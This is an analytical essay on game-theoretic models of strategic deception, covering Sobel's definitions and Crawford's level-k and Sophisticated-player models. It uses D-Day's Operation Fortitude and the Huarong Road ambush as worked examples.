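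A Receiver can have correct beliefs about strategies and still be wrong about the Sender he faces. Out of 100 Senders, 50 are friends and 50 are enemies. About 21 of the enemies lie in the first round, which leaves 79 Senders who told the truth, 50 of them friends. A Receiver who puts the chance of a friend at 63% is right about the 79 as a group but much too trusting of each of the 29 enemies among them. Private information is essential to this deception, because the Sender knows whether he is a friend or an enemy, while the Receiver can infer from the strategies only how many there are of each.

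Ignoring the messages would not help the Receiver either. If he always picked ½, he would lose 1.25 on average over the two rounds, compared with 1.11 when he listens and is sometimes deceived. Sobel makes the same point about cheap talk with partly shared interests, where the Receiver can know that some messages will mislead him and still prefer hearing them to babbling.

Not everyone accepts Sobel's use of "deception". He cites a paper in which Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani reserve the word for beliefs that conflict with the equilibrium strategies, which rules out deception in equilibrium by definition. The philosophers Don Fallis and Peter J. Lewis, quoted in the essay *Maybe Lying Can't Exist*, similarly agree that a predator's copy of its prey's mating signal seems deceptive but deny that it is. Sobel's usage is closer to ordinary speech. A bank that knows 2% of its customers are fraudsters,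 and prices its loans accordingly, has still been deceived by each fraudster it lends to. But the narrower usage preserves a real distinction between a Receiver who misjudges one case and a Receiver who misunderstands the game.

Deception in Sobel's sense need not harm the Receiver. He calls a message *damaging* if another message would have led the Receiver to an action that was better for the Receiver given the facts. Suppose the Allies are going to Normandy, and one message would leave the Germans 60% sure of Calais and 40% sure of Normandy, so that they defend Calais. Another message leaves them with 45% on Calais, 30% on Normandy and 25% on Brittany. This second message is deceptive, because compared with the first it makes the truth less likely and adds a false possibility. But if the Germans have a reserve that could cover both Normandy and Brittany, they will now use it and be in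 the right place. Sobel also gives a stricter definition, under which a message is deceptive only if another message would have moved the Receiver's beliefs straight towards the truth. He proves that deception in this sense always damages a Receiver who responds optimally, whatever the Receiver wants, provided that it changes the Receiver's best action. Sobel's later talk, *On the Relationship Between Damage and Deception* (2024), extends this result to a family of definitions, each matched to the kinds of Receiver for whom deception and damage coincide.

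Under these definitions, deception is impossible in the original invasion game because the Allies' only secret is their plan. Sobel observes that Crawford's model changes this by adding Senders who follow fixed rules. Announcing "Calais" then gives the Germans information about what kind of Sender is speaking, which is a fact rather than a plan, so deception becomes possible even though the message is free and the Germans know the Allies are their enemy.

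## Simple rules for sending and reading messages

Crawford took his fixed rules from a theory of how people play a game that is new to them. Some of the best-known evidence for it comes from an experiment the economist Rosemarie Nagel published in 1995. In one version, groups of 15 to 18 people each guessed a number from 0 to 100, and whoever came closest to half the group's average won a prize. The average can't exceed 100, so a guess above 50 makes no sense. If everyone sees that, a guess above 25 makes no sense either, and so on down to 0, which is the only equilibrium. Crawford (2005) reports in *Outguessing and Deception in Novel Strategic Situations* that nobody guessed 0 at first and that the guesses bunched at 25, 12.5 and 6.25.

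*Level-k reasoning* accounts for the bunching. A level-0 player guesses at random, averaging 50. A level-1 player assumes everyone else is at level 0 and guesses half of 50, or 25. A level-2 player assumes everyone else is at level 1 and guesses half of 25, or 12.5. Players above level 0 understand the game and respond rationally to their beliefs about the other players, but those beliefs are too simple. They also avoid the circular reasoning that makes equilibrium hard to work out, because each level's guess depends only on the guess one level below.

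### From honesty to double bluff

For the invasion game, Crawford starts from honesty and trust instead of random play. His level-0 Sender, W0, announces the coast he will attack. His level-0 Receiver, S0, defends whichever coast the message names. W stands for "wily" and S for "skeptical", but these words describe only the higher levels.

W1 expects to face S0, who will guard whichever coast W1 names and leave the other open. W1 wants Calais left open, so he says "Normandy" and attacks Calais. S1 expects to face W1, so he guards the coast the sender does not name. W2 expects S1 to do this, so he says "Calais" to send S1 to Normandy, and then attacks Calais as announced.

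| Rule | Expects to face | What he does | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| W0 | no one in particular | says "Calais", attacks Calais | Truthteller |
| S0 | W0 | defends the coast named | Believer |
| W1 | S0 | says "Normandy", attacks Calais | Liar |
| S1 | W1 | defends the coast not named | Inverter |
| W2 | S1 | says "Calais", attacks Calais | Truthteller |
| S2 | W2 | defends the coast named | Believer |
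| W3 | S2 | says "Normandy", attacks Calais | Liar |
| S3 | W3 | defends the coast not named | Inverter |

W3 faces the same problem as W1, so the rules repeat from there. All odd-numbered Senders are Liars and all even-numbered Senders are Truthtellers. Odd-numbered Receivers are Inverters and even-numbered Receivers are Believers. Crawford can therefore ignore the levels and consider only how common each of the four types is.

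S1's response to "Calais" is a weak point in the analysis. He thinks he is facing W1, who always says "Normandy", so he should never hear "Calais". If he does, in Crawford's table he assumes that W1 has departed from his usual message and will now attack Normandy. He could just as reasonably conclude that he was wrong about the Sender, that this one is honest, and that he should guard Calais. W2's double bluff works only if S1 reacts in the first way, and the idea of a best response doesn't guarantee that he will.

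### Too clever by one step

A Liar beats a Believer but loses to an Inverter, and a Truthteller beats an Inverter but loses to a Believer. Against S1, who inverts messages, W2 wins by telling the truth. W3, who reasons one step further, says "Normandy" and attacks Calais, where S1 is defending. W1 loses in the same way, so against S1, W3 does no better than a Sender two levels below him. More reasoning can also hurt the Receiver. Against W2, S0 believes the message and guards the right coast, while S3 inverts it and guards the wrong one.

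In general, the Sender wins when one player's level is odd and the other's is even, and otherwise the Receiver wins. A Sender two levels above the Receiver therefore does no better than one at the same level, and a Receiver one level above the Sender loses.

So a player's behaviour also reveals little about how hard he has thought. The Germans who believed in a landing at Calais may have been credulous, like S0, or they may have reasoned, like S2, that the Allies would expect them to invert the message and would therefore tell the truth. Crawford allows for both explanations, and we can't tell from the historical outcome which is right.

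### Why the simple Senders all choose Calais

Every Mortal Sender from W1 upwards is sure his ruse will work. A successful ruse is worth *a* at Calais and 1 in Normandy, and *a* is greater than 1, so he goes to Calais. W0 also goes there, but this is an assumption, because he isn't responding to anyone.

Calais is still the better target if the Sender thinks his ruse has the same probability *c* of working at either coast, since attacking Calais is then worth *ca* and attacking Normandy only *c*. But Normandy can be better if he thinks the ruse is more likely to work there. Suppose that *a* = 1.5, and that the Germans will guard Calais 75% of the time after hearing "Calais" but leave it open only 45% of the time after hearing "Normandy". Attacking Normandy then gains 0.75 on average, and attacking Calais gains 0.45 × 1.5 = 0.675. The Allies were probably in a similar position in 1944, since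 the Germans already expected an attack at Calais. Mortal Senders can't take this into account, because they assume the Receiver reacts only to the message.

No Mortal Sender does what the Allies did, which was to say "Calais" and land at Normandy. Crawford remarks that if the Allies were Mortal, they were Liars. He is right that they lied, but a Liar in his table says "Normandy" and lands at Calais.

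### Kongming and Cao Cao

The ambush on the Huarong Road shows how two of these rules interact. In Crawford's version of the game, if Cao Cao is captured, he loses 2 and Kongming gains 2. Each general also gains 1 for being on the comfortable Main Road. Cao Cao's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Kongming waits on the Main Road | Kongming waits on the Huarong Road |
|---|---|---|
| **Cao Cao takes the Main Road** | −1, 3 | 1, 0 |
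| **Cao Cao takes the Huarong Road** | 0, 1 | −2, 2 |

Without any signal, the only equilibrium has Kongming choosing the Main Road with probability 3/4 and Cao Cao choosing it with probability 1/4. The chance of a capture is then 3/4 × 1/4 = 3/16 on each road. In the invasion game, unequal odds partly explained the landing in Normandy. Here the odds are equal, so the campfires have to explain why the capture happened on the Huarong Road.

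The novel gives both generals' reasoning. Cao Cao, relying on his military texts, expects a lie and inverts the message, as S1 does. Kongming cites the tactic of "letting weak points look weak and strong points look strong". He expects an Inverter and tells the truth, as W2 does.

Crawford has numbered these levels in two ways. *Minicourse on “Level-k Thinking”* (2008) compares Cao Cao's reasoning to level 1 and Kongming's to level 2, as in the table above. In the later lecture slides, Cao Cao is at level 2 and Kongming at level 3. Only the counting seems to differ. In the table, the Receiver S1 responds to the Sender W1, who has the same level number. If every player instead responds to the level below his own, a level-1 Receiver responds to an honest Sender and so still believes the message. Receivers then begin inverting messages at level 2, and Senders begin the truthful double bluff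 at level 3.

The rules explain why Kongming told the truth and why Cao Cao did not believe him, but not why Kongming chose the Huarong Road. If Kongming had followed W2, he would have lit his fires on the Main Road and waited there. Cao Cao would have inverted that signal too and taken the Main Road, giving Kongming a payoff of 3 instead of 2. Like the Allies, Kongming got the less valuable of two possible wins, which Mortal Senders never attempt.

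The story is weak evidence. Crawford values fiction because it can show what the characters are thinking, which we can seldom observe in a real battle, but a novelist chooses both the thoughts and the outcome. The passage shows that Luo Guanzhong was familiar with the double bluff, but not how many real generals would fall for one.

### The choice of starting point

In games without messages, level-k models usually start from random play. Starting from random play in the invasion game produces quite different Senders. At *a* = 1.5, level-1 Allies think that each coast is equally likely to be open, so they expect 0.75 from attacking Calais and 0.5 from attacking Normandy. Level-1 Germans think that each attack is equally likely and guard Calais, where failing to stop an attack would do them more harm. Each higher level responds to the level below it.

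| Level | Allies attack | Germans defend |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Calais | Calais |
| 2 | Normandy | Calais |
| 3 | Normandy | Normandy |
| 4 | Calais | Normandy |
| 5 | Calais | Calais |

If the Allies are at level 2 or 3 and the Germans are at level 1 or 2, the Allies land in Normandy while the Germans guard Calais, even if no message is sent. Crawford finds the same reasoning in M. M. Kaye's novel *The Far Pavilions*, whose hero can flee south or north towards the Himalayas as winter approaches. His mentor tells him to ride north because his pursuers will be sure he has gone south, where it is warmer. Crawford classes the hero as level 3, the highest level he has found in fiction.

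The choice of starting point therefore determines whether simple Senders ever attack Normandy. Crawford defends assuming honesty and trust by arguing that people who hear a message, even from an enemy, first try to understand its literal meaning and only then ask why the enemy sent it. This is plausible, though he concedes that the evidence is limited. He also stresses that level 0 need not describe many real people. It is mainly what level-1 players imagine about others, and experimenters usually estimate that few if any of their subjects are level 0.

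Other researchers have started from an honest Sender and a Receiver who acts at random. Crawford calls the disagreement "partly semantic", because a level-1 Receiver who responds to an honest Sender still believes the message, so believers exist one level higher. But the disagreement is also partly substantive, because a level-1 Sender who thinks that the Receiver ignores messages doesn't care which one he sends, and the model needs another rule to determine whether he lies.

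S0 abandons Calais completely as soon as he hears "Normandy", although a level-1 German would guard it based on the stakes alone. A compromise would be a Receiver who starts with the literal meaning of the message but also considers which coast would be worse to lose, as real commanders probably do.

A modeller who can choose level 0 freely might be able to fit almost any data. Crawford describes how he and Nagore Iriberri tested for this danger. They began with an experiment by Rubinstein, Tversky and Heller in which one player hides something in one of four places labelled A, B, A and A, and another player looks for it. In equilibrium both players choose each place with a probability of 25%, but 37% of hiders and 46% of seekers chose the A in the middle. Crawford and Iriberri could explain this with a level-0 player who favours the places that stand out, which are the two ends and the B.

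They then applied the idea to a card game in which players choose an ace, a two, a three or a joker. They already knew that players chose aces 22% of the time over 105 rounds, more than the 20% equilibrium predicts, and that their model could not plausibly produce this surplus. They guessed that the surplus would be missing from the players' first choices, and it was. Only 8% of players in one role and 16% in the other began with an ace, while 56% and 64% began with the joker, compared with the 40% equilibrium predicts. Assuming that level-0 players favour aces and jokers explains these first choices.

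This is a real success, because the data could have contradicted the prediction. It supports starting points based on simple psychology, but it concerns labels rather than messages. Experiments on exaggerated reports of facts test the honest starting point more directly.

### How many Senders must attack Calais?

The assumption matters because, if every Mortal Sender attacks Calais, a rational Receiver who expects to meet one should guard Calais whatever the message says. But not all of them need to attack Calais for this to hold. As in the game without messages, the Receiver should guard Calais whenever the chance of an attack there is above 1/(1 + *a*), or 40% at *a* = 1.5. A fair number of Mortal Senders could therefore follow the random-start rules and attack Normandy without changing the Receiver's decision, provided they did not all send the same message.

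### Responding to a mixture of levels

A level-3 player in these models thinks that everyone else is at level 2, which is a strange belief for a thoughtful person. In the *cognitive hierarchy* model of Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), each player instead responds to a mixture of all lower levels. The levels follow a Poisson distribution, which is standard for counts and depends only on the average level.

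Crawford cites one of Camerer's examples, a game much like the invasion without messages. One player can win either 2 or 1, and his opponent wins 1 by stopping him. Equilibrium predicts that the first player will try for the larger prize half the time. The hierarchy model, with an average level of 1.62, predicts 68%, which is much closer to the actual 72%. For the opponent, equilibrium predicts one of the two choices 33% of the time, which matches the actual figure, and the hierarchy model does somewhat worse at 26%.

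With messages, the mixture changes how the higher levels behave. The level-0 Sender is still honest and the level-0 Receiver still trusting, and everyone above level 0 responds to the lower levels on the other side.

1. Receivers at levels 0 and 1 believe the message, so Senders at levels 1 and 2 say "Normandy" and attack Calais.
2. A level-2 Receiver expects either an honest Sender, who says "Calais" and goes there, or a level-1 Liar, who says "Normandy" and also goes to Calais. He guards Calais whatever he hears.
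3. A level-3 Sender expects some Believers and some Receivers who always guard Calais. If he says "Normandy" and attacks Calais, he gains *a* against the Believers only. If he says "Calais" and attacks Normandy, he gains 1 against everyone.

In a Poisson distribution with an average level of 2, levels 0, 1 and 2 occur in the proportions 1 : 2 : 2, so the level-3 Sender expects 60% Believers. At *a* = 1.5, attacking Calais is worth 0.9 to him and attacking Normandy is worth 1, so he announces Calais and lands in Normandy, as the Allies did with Operation Fortitude. At *a* = 2, Calais is worth 1.2 and he attacks there instead. The rule that Mortal Senders always attack Calais therefore depends on each of them imagining only one kind of Receiver. In 2008 Crawford regarded the choice between the two models as an open empirical question. The Poisson distribution loses little accuracy in some data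 sets and is too restrictive in others.

### Do people have a fixed level?

Miguel Costa-Gomes and Crawford had 88 people play 16 different two-person guessing games without learning any results between games. Each game allowed between 200 and 800 possible guesses, so people were unlikely to match a rule's exact prediction by luck. Crawford reports that 43 of the 88 matched a single rule exactly in at least seven games. Of these, 20 were at level 1, 12 at level 2 and 3 at level 3, and the other 8 played the equilibrium. About half of the subjects therefore followed a recognisable rule across similar games, and the rest did not do so as clearly.

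That falls far short of showing that a person reasons at the same level in different kinds of games. Crawford says that the mix of levels in a population is fairly stable across games, mostly levels 1 and 2 with perhaps some level 3. But his estimates for the hiding game are 19% at level 1, 32% at level 2, 24% at level 3 and 25% at level 4. Those players look far more sophisticated than those in the guessing games. They were different people, so the comparison proves nothing about any individual, but it suggests that the game affects how far people reason.

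Crawford's model of deception does not need to assume that each person has a fixed level of reasoning, because it needs only the proportions of the four types in the game being played. But it is unusually sensitive to those proportions. In Nagel's game, moving from level 1 to level 2 lowers a player's guess from 25 to 12.5, whereas in the invasion game, moving up one level takes a Receiver from believing every message to believing the opposite. So a Sender who has learned from other games roughly how far people reason may still not know whether to lie.

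## When a rational Sender lies

In Crawford's model, chance picks the Sender from one population and the Receiver from another, and Sophisticated players know the make-up of both. Take an undefended Calais to be worth *a* = 1.4 and suppose the populations look like this:

| Senders | Share | Receivers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liars: say "Normandy", attack Calais | 0.60 | Believers: defend the coast named | 0.45 |
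| Truthtellers: say "Calais", attack Calais | 0.20 | Inverters: defend the coast not named | 0.15 |
| Sophisticated | 0.20 | Sophisticated | 0.40 |

### The reduced game

Mortal players never adjust to other players, so Crawford treats their behaviour as fixed. This leaves a game between a Sophisticated Sender and a Sophisticated Receiver, which he calls the *reduced game*. Each of them averages his payoffs over all the opponents he might face, Mortal or Sophisticated.

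Suppose a Sophisticated Sender is going to Normandy, and Sophisticated Receivers guard Calais whatever they hear. If he says "Calais", the Believers guard Calais too, so he wins against 85% of Receivers (45% Believers and 40% Sophisticated). If he says "Normandy", the Inverters guard Calais instead of the Believers, so he wins against only 55% (15% Inverters and 40% Sophisticated). Lying therefore raises his chance of winning by 30 percentage points, and in this sense the message is no longer cheap talk, even though sending it has no direct effect on his payoff.

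The change of message doesn't affect the Sophisticated Receiver's payoff, because he guards the wrong coast against this Sender either way. The Sender's 0.30 comes from Mortal Receivers, who aren't players in the reduced game, so the reduced game is not zero-sum. Each battle is still zero-sum, but the Sender's average covers all Receivers and the Receiver's average covers all Senders, so the two averages need not add up to zero.

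### What the message reveals

A Sophisticated Receiver treats the announced coast as evidence about the Sender's type. All Liars say "Normandy" and all Truthtellers say "Calais", so each message rules out one kind of Mortal Sender.

Write *s*, *t* and *l* for the shares of Sophisticated Senders, Truthtellers and Liars, and let *y* be the probability that a Sophisticated Sender says "Calais". Bayes' rule gives the chance that the Sender is Sophisticated:

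- after "Calais", *ys* / (*ys* + *t*)
- after "Normandy", (1 − *y*)*s* / ((1 − *y*)*s* + *l*)

If Sophisticated Senders always say "Calais", then *y* = 1. The first formula gives 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.5, and the second gives zero. A Receiver who hears "Normandy" knows that the Sender is a Liar.

Mortal Senders use both messages, so both formulas are always defined and a Sophisticated Receiver, unlike the Mortal S1, never hears a message he thought impossible.

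### Why the Sophisticated Germans guard Calais

After "Calais", with *y* = 1, the two Sophisticated players face the following payoffs. The Sender's comes first in each cell.

| | Receiver defends Normandy | Receiver defends Calais |
|---|---|---|
| **Sender attacks Calais** | 0.77, −1.40 | 0.21, 0 |
| **Sender attacks Normandy** | 0.45, −0.70 | 0.85, −0.50 |

In the bottom row, half of the Senders who say "Calais" are Truthtellers who attack Calais, and the other half are Sophisticated Senders who attack Normandy. A Receiver who defends Calais loses 1 against the Sophisticated Senders, or 0.5 on average. One who defends Normandy loses 1.4 against the Truthtellers, or 0.7 on average. In the top row, everyone attacks Calais, so the Receiver loses nothing by defending it.

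Defending Calais is better in both rows, so the Receiver does not have to guess what the Sophisticated Sender will do. If only some Sophisticated Senders said "Calais", Truthtellers would make up a larger share of those saying it, and the case for defending Calais would be stronger. Defending Calais is also better after "Normandy", however many Sophisticated Senders say it, because they could be at most a quarter of the Senders saying it (0.2 out of 0.8), and the rest are Liars who will attack Calais.

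This answers part of the complaint that equilibrium requires players to know each other's strategies. Here the Receiver needs to know only the payoffs and the proportions of the types. The Sender needs to know these too, and must expect a Sophisticated Receiver to be rational. Neither has to solve for a probability that depends on the other's probability. Crawford notes that finding the pure-strategy equilibria of his model never takes more than three steps, each of which eliminates a plan that does worse than another against everything the opponent might still do. Two steps are enough in this example.

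Knowing the proportions is a lot to expect of anyone. Crawford calls them simple, portable facts that people could learn from many conflicts only roughly like the one at hand. A commander might well learn that most enemies who bluff are heading for the obvious target. It is harder to see how he would learn whether Believers outnumber Inverters among German staff officers, since one more step of reasoning easily turns a Believer into an Inverter.

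### Why the Sophisticated Allies land in Normandy

Since Sophisticated Receivers always guard Calais, the Sender has four plans to compare. The table shows his average gain from each, first for the original Receivers and then for two other populations. The column headings list the shares of Believers (*b*), Inverters (*i*) and Sophisticated Receivers (*r*), in that order.

| Sender's plan | Gain | 0.45, 0.15, 0.40 | 0.70, 0.10, 0.20 | 0.15, 0.45, 0.40 |
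|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say "Calais", attack Calais | *ai* | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Say "Normandy", attack Calais | *ab* | 0.63 | **0.98** | 0.21 |
| Say "Calais", attack Normandy | *b* + *r* | **0.85** | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Say "Normandy", attack Normandy | *i* + *r* | 0.55 | 0.30 | **0.85** |

In the original population, the Sender's best plan is to say "Calais" and attack Normandy, which is what Crawford needed to explain. In the rest of this report, "the Fortitude equilibrium" means that a Sophisticated Sender announces the obvious target and attacks the other one, while a Sophisticated Receiver defends the obvious one.

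The model explains why the Allies did not feint at Normandy and attack Calais, the more valuable target. That plan wins 1.4 each time it works, but it works only against Believers, because no announcement will get a Sophisticated Receiver to leave Calais open. He leaves Normandy open without any persuasion, so a Sender who attacks there wins against him as well as against the Believers.

The general rule follows from the table. The message affects only Mortal Receivers, so the Sender picks the one that fools the commoner kind. He can then attack Calais and win *a* from that kind alone, or attack Normandy and win 1 from everybody except the rarer kind. Calais is better if

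*a* × (larger Mortal share) > 1 − (smaller Mortal share),

or, put another way, if *a* times the larger share plus the smaller share exceeds 1. For the original population, the sum is 1.4 × 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.78, so he goes to Normandy.

Unlike the Sender in the standard theory, a Sophisticated Sender is more willing to attack Calais when it is worth more. With the original Receivers, he attacks Normandy when *a* is below 0.85 / 0.45, or about 1.89, and Calais when *a* is above that.

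The Fortitude equilibrium also requires the Receiver to be willing to leave Normandy open. He is willing if *s* < *at*, because he then loses less to Sophisticated Senders at Normandy than he would lose to Truthtellers at an open Calais. In the example, *s* is 0.2 and *at* is 1.4 × 0.2 = 0.28, so the condition holds. If Sophisticated Senders became common enough to break this condition, the Receiver would want to guard Normandy after hearing "Calais", and at least one side would have to randomise.

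Crawford's list of equilibria contains two versions of this one, which differ only in what the Sender would do after sending the wrong message by mistake, a difference nobody ever observes. If he sent "Normandy" by mistake in the example, he would do better to attack Calais, for a payoff of 0.63, than Normandy, for 0.55. If the share of Believers were below 1/(1 + *a*), about 42% here, he would still attack Normandy.

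### Who gains and who loses

| Sender | Average payoff | Receiver | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated | 0.85 | Sophisticated | −0.20 |
| Liar | 0.63 | Inverter | −0.28 |
| Truthteller | 0.21 | Believer | −1.04 |

Liars gain 1.4 from each Believer, and Truthtellers gain 1.4 from each Inverter. The Believer loses 0.6 × 1.4 = 0.84 to Liars at Calais and another 0.20 to Sophisticated Senders at Normandy. The Inverter loses only to Truthtellers, by 0.2 × 1.4 = 0.28. The Sophisticated Receiver loses only to Sophisticated Senders, because he always guards Calais.

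If fully rational enemies played without any Mortals, the Sender would gain 1.4 / 2.4, or 0.58, and the Receiver would lose the same amount. Both Sophisticated players do much better here, with the Sender gaining 0.85 and the Receiver losing only 0.20. Believers bear most of the losses.

The model also explains the Germans' beliefs better than the standard theory does. In the standard equilibrium at *a* = 1.4, the Germans think an attack on Calais is only 42% likely. In the Fortitude equilibrium, a Sophisticated Receiver who hears "Calais" can hold any belief above 42%. He puts the probability of an attack there at 50% in the example, and would put it at 67% if Sophisticated Senders were half as common as Truthtellers. In this model, then, a rational high command could have thought Calais the more likely target.

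How much the model explains depends on what one takes as given. If the Allies were Sophisticated, the probability that they land in Normandy while the Germans defend Calais is 85%, compared with 34% in the standard theory. But four Senders in five are Mortal and attack Calais, so for a Sender picked at random the probability is 0.2 × 0.85, or 17%, which is lower than in the standard theory. Knowing that the Sender said "Calais" raises it only to about 43%. The model therefore describes how good deceivers behave, and using it to explain D-Day requires assuming that the Allies were among them. That assumption seems reasonable, since the people running the operation were reading the enemy's orders.

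### When Calais is worth the lie

If the share of Believers rises to 0.70, with 0.10 Inverters and 0.20 Sophisticated Receivers, the sum is 1.4 × 0.70 + 0.10 = 1.08, which exceeds 1. The Sender says "Normandy", attacks Calais and gains 0.98, whereas landing at Normandy would have gained him 0.90. He prefers the bigger prize at Calais because there are now so many Believers, and so few Sophisticated Receivers to win against at Normandy.

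The Sophisticated Receiver loses nothing in this case, because every Sender attacks Calais and he defends it. The Sophisticated Sender behaves just as a Liar does and earns the same payoff. Crawford says that Sophisticated players do strictly better than their Mortal counterparts in every pure equilibrium, but his table of payoffs shows this tie.

Crawford's later summaries leave out this equilibrium. In his 2019 slides, he says that there is never a sensible equilibrium in which Sophisticated Senders try for the more beneficial win. *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*, his survey with Costa-Gomes and Iriberri, likewise concludes that in any pure equilibrium the Allies must feint at Calais and attack Normandy. These claims are too strong, because the 0.98 in the table is a counterexample, and the 2001 slides list the equilibrium and the condition for it.

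The survey does contain a sound argument for something slightly weaker, namely that no pure equilibrium has a Sophisticated Receiver guarding Normandy. The full case goes like this:

1. After a message that Sophisticated Senders don't use, only Mortal Senders are left. They all attack Calais, so the Receiver guards Calais.
2. After the message that Sophisticated Senders do use, suppose they attack Calais. Then everyone who sends it attacks Calais, and again the Receiver guards Calais. So he can never be caught at Normandy while a predictable Sophisticated Sender lands at Calais.
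3. Suppose instead that they attack Normandy and the Receiver guards it. The Sender then wins only against one kind of Mortal, at 1 apiece. If he reverses both the message and the target, he fools the same Mortals at Calais for *a* apiece. Since *a* is greater than 1, he would switch, and the supposed equilibrium falls apart.

This establishes where the Sophisticated Germans must be, but not where the Allies go. That depends on whether the Allies gain more from the Believers at Calais than from the Believers and the Sophisticated Germans together at Normandy.

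The verbal argument in the 2019 slides has the same gap. Crawford reasons that if Sophisticated Senders always said "Normandy" and went to Calais, a Sender who said "Calais" would be taken for a Mortal. The Sophisticated Receiver would then leave Normandy open, and the Sender would be tempted to go there. But doing so would give the Sender a payoff of 0.90, which is less than the 0.98 he already gets.

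### Deceiving with the truth

The last column of the table of plans shows what happens when the Senders stay the same but the shares of the two Mortal Receiver types are swapped, so that Inverters make up 0.45 of Receivers and Believers 0.15. The Sender says "Normandy" and attacks Normandy. The Inverters take the announcement for a lie and go to Calais, where the Sophisticated Receivers already are, so the Sender gains 0.85 by telling the truth.

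The Sophisticated Sender now shares his message with the Liars instead of the Truthtellers, so the Receiver's condition becomes that *s* is less than *al*. Here 0.2 is well below 1.4 × 0.6 = 0.84. A Sophisticated Receiver who hears "Normandy" puts a 25% chance on the Sender being Sophisticated, so his expected loss is 0.25 if he guards Calais and 0.75 × 1.4 = 1.05 if he guards Normandy. Because there are three times as many Liars as Truthtellers, a true message hides the Sophisticated Sender among more Senders than a false one did.

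If there were 0.70 Inverters and 0.10 Believers, he would say "Calais" and attack Calais, so his message would also be true. Whether he lies therefore depends only on which kind of Mortal Receiver is more common. The coast he attacks depends on how much more common that kind is and on *a*.

Crawford interprets Kongming's campfires as an example of this equilibrium. In his 2005 lecture, he calls the difference between Kongming's true message and the Allies' false one "unimportant", since both Senders picked the message that would fool the Receiver and then took the lesser win. The equilibrium can also explain the choice of the Huarong Road, which the Mortal rules could not. A Sophisticated Kongming may prefer that road because Sophisticated fugitives take it.

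The idea carries over better than the numbers do. Suppose again that Inverters are the more common type of Mortal. With Crawford's payoffs for the story, Kongming gains 1 + 2*i* if he lights fires on the Main Road and waits there, which catches the Inverters. The 1 is for the comfort of the road. The Huarong ambush catches both the Inverters and the Sophisticated, and gains him 2(*i* + *r*), which is larger only if *r* is above one half. A Sophisticated Cao Cao who sees fires on the Huarong Road will take it only if he thinks the chance of a Sophisticated Kongming is below one quarter.

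The explanation therefore requires most players in Cao Cao's position to be Sophisticated and most in Kongming's not to be. Crawford's payoffs are only illustrative, and different ones would weaken this requirement. Still, the case for treating the two episodes as one phenomenon depends on the qualitative pattern.

### Are the proportions plausible?

Crawford checks the conditions for the Fortitude equilibrium at *a* = 1.4, assuming three Believers for every Inverter and three Liars for every Truthteller.

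With *i* = *b*/3, the Sender prefers Normandy if 1.4*b* + *b*/3 is less than 1, that is, if Believers make up less than 58% of Receivers. With *t* = (1 − *s*)/4, the Receiver guards Calais if *s* is less than 0.35(1 − *s*), that is, if Sophisticated Senders make up less than 26% of Senders. Crawford considers both ranges plausible, and thinks a population with more than 58% Believers, in which the Allies would have attacked Calais, "maybe less realistic".

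Together, these limits are tight, though each looks generous on its own. If Believers are below 0.58 and Inverters are a third as common, then Mortals make up at most 77% of the Receivers, and at least 23% must be Sophisticated. The limit on Believers therefore amounts to requiring enough Sophisticated Germans to make winning against them worthwhile. Crawford wants to explain Fortitude without supposing that one side was cleverer than the other, and if the Sophisticated share is the same on both sides, it has to lie between 23% and 26%.

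| Value of Calais, *a* | Ratio in both populations | Fortitude equilibrium needs a common Sophisticated share of |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 3 to 1 | 7% to 22% |
| 1.4 | 3 to 1 | 23% to 26% |
| 1.5 | 3 to 1 | no common share works |
| 1.4 | 1 to 1 | 17% to 41% |

At *a* = 1.4 and a ratio of three to one, having few Sophisticated players isn't enough to produce the Fortitude equilibrium, although Crawford often describes it as what happens when they are rare. If 10% of each side are Sophisticated, Believers make up 67.5% of the Receivers. Announcing Normandy and attacking Calais then gains the Sender 0.945, against 0.775 for the Fortitude plan. The equilibrium requires enough Sophisticated Receivers to make the Sender prefer attacking Normandy, and few enough Sophisticated Senders that those Receivers still leave it undefended. The worked example satisfies both conditions comfortably only because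 it has twice as many Sophisticated Receivers as Sophisticated Senders.

There is also no reason to expect a three-to-one split on both sides. The 35 people whom Costa-Gomes and Crawford matched to levels 1, 2 and 3 in their guessing games provide a very rough check. If each player responds to the level below his own, levels 1 and 2 lie as Senders and only level 3 tells the truth, which gives 32 Liars to 3 Truthtellers. As Receivers, level 1 believes and the other two invert, which gives 20 Believers to 15 Inverters. At *a* = 1.4, the Fortitude equilibrium would then require more than 19% of Receivers but fewer than 11% of Senders to be Sophisticated. The limit on Senders is low because there are so few Truthtellers for a Sophisticated Sender who says "Calais" to be mistaken for.

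Those people were guessing numbers and received no messages, so their behavior hardly refutes Crawford's result. But it suggests that the Fortitude equilibrium is less typical of simple populations than his two limiting cases imply. His broader claim holds up better, since Sophisticated players still exploit Mortals under other mixes of player types, though not always by landing in Normandy.

### Is the Sophisticated Receiver deceived?

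When Crawford writes that the Fortitude equilibrium "deceives" or "fools" a Sophisticated Receiver, he puts those words in quotation marks, which seems right. This Receiver knows that half of the Senders who say "Calais" will attack Normandy. He defends Calais anyway, because a loss there would be worse than a loss in Normandy.

The Sophisticated Receiver's beliefs are more accurate after the lie. Before any message, he thinks there is a 20% chance of an attack on Normandy, since only Sophisticated Senders go there. Hearing "Calais" raises this to 50%. If the same Sender had truthfully said "Normandy", the Receiver would have taken him for a Liar and put the chance at zero. By Sobel's proposed definition, therefore, the false message does not deceive the Sophisticated Receiver. It does deceive the Believer, who becomes certain of the wrong coast and would have been right if the Sender had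 told him the truth.

The false announcement did not cause the Receiver to put his army in the wrong place. He guards Calais after either message, so his army would have been there even if the Allies had said "Normandy". In ordinary speech we might well still call him deceived, because he heard a false announcement from someone who was counting on his army being in the wrong place.

In the Fortitude equilibrium, the Sender chooses a message that influences Believers but does not change what rational Germans do. A Sophisticated German high command would have kept its troops at Calais with or without Patton's phantom army.

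In June 1944, Hitler called off the Fifteenth Army's move to Normandy after a double agent reported that Calais would be attacked next. He looks much more like a Believer than like a Receiver who knowingly accepts the lesser loss. The comparison is loose, because this happened after the first landing and the situation had more stages than Crawford's game.

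## When rational players are common

The Fortitude equilibrium no longer holds once *s*, the share of Sophisticated Senders, exceeds *a* times the share of Truthtellers, *t*. A Sophisticated Receiver who hears "Calais" would then rather guard Normandy, so the Sophisticated Sender would want to attack Calais, and the circular reasoning of the original game returns.

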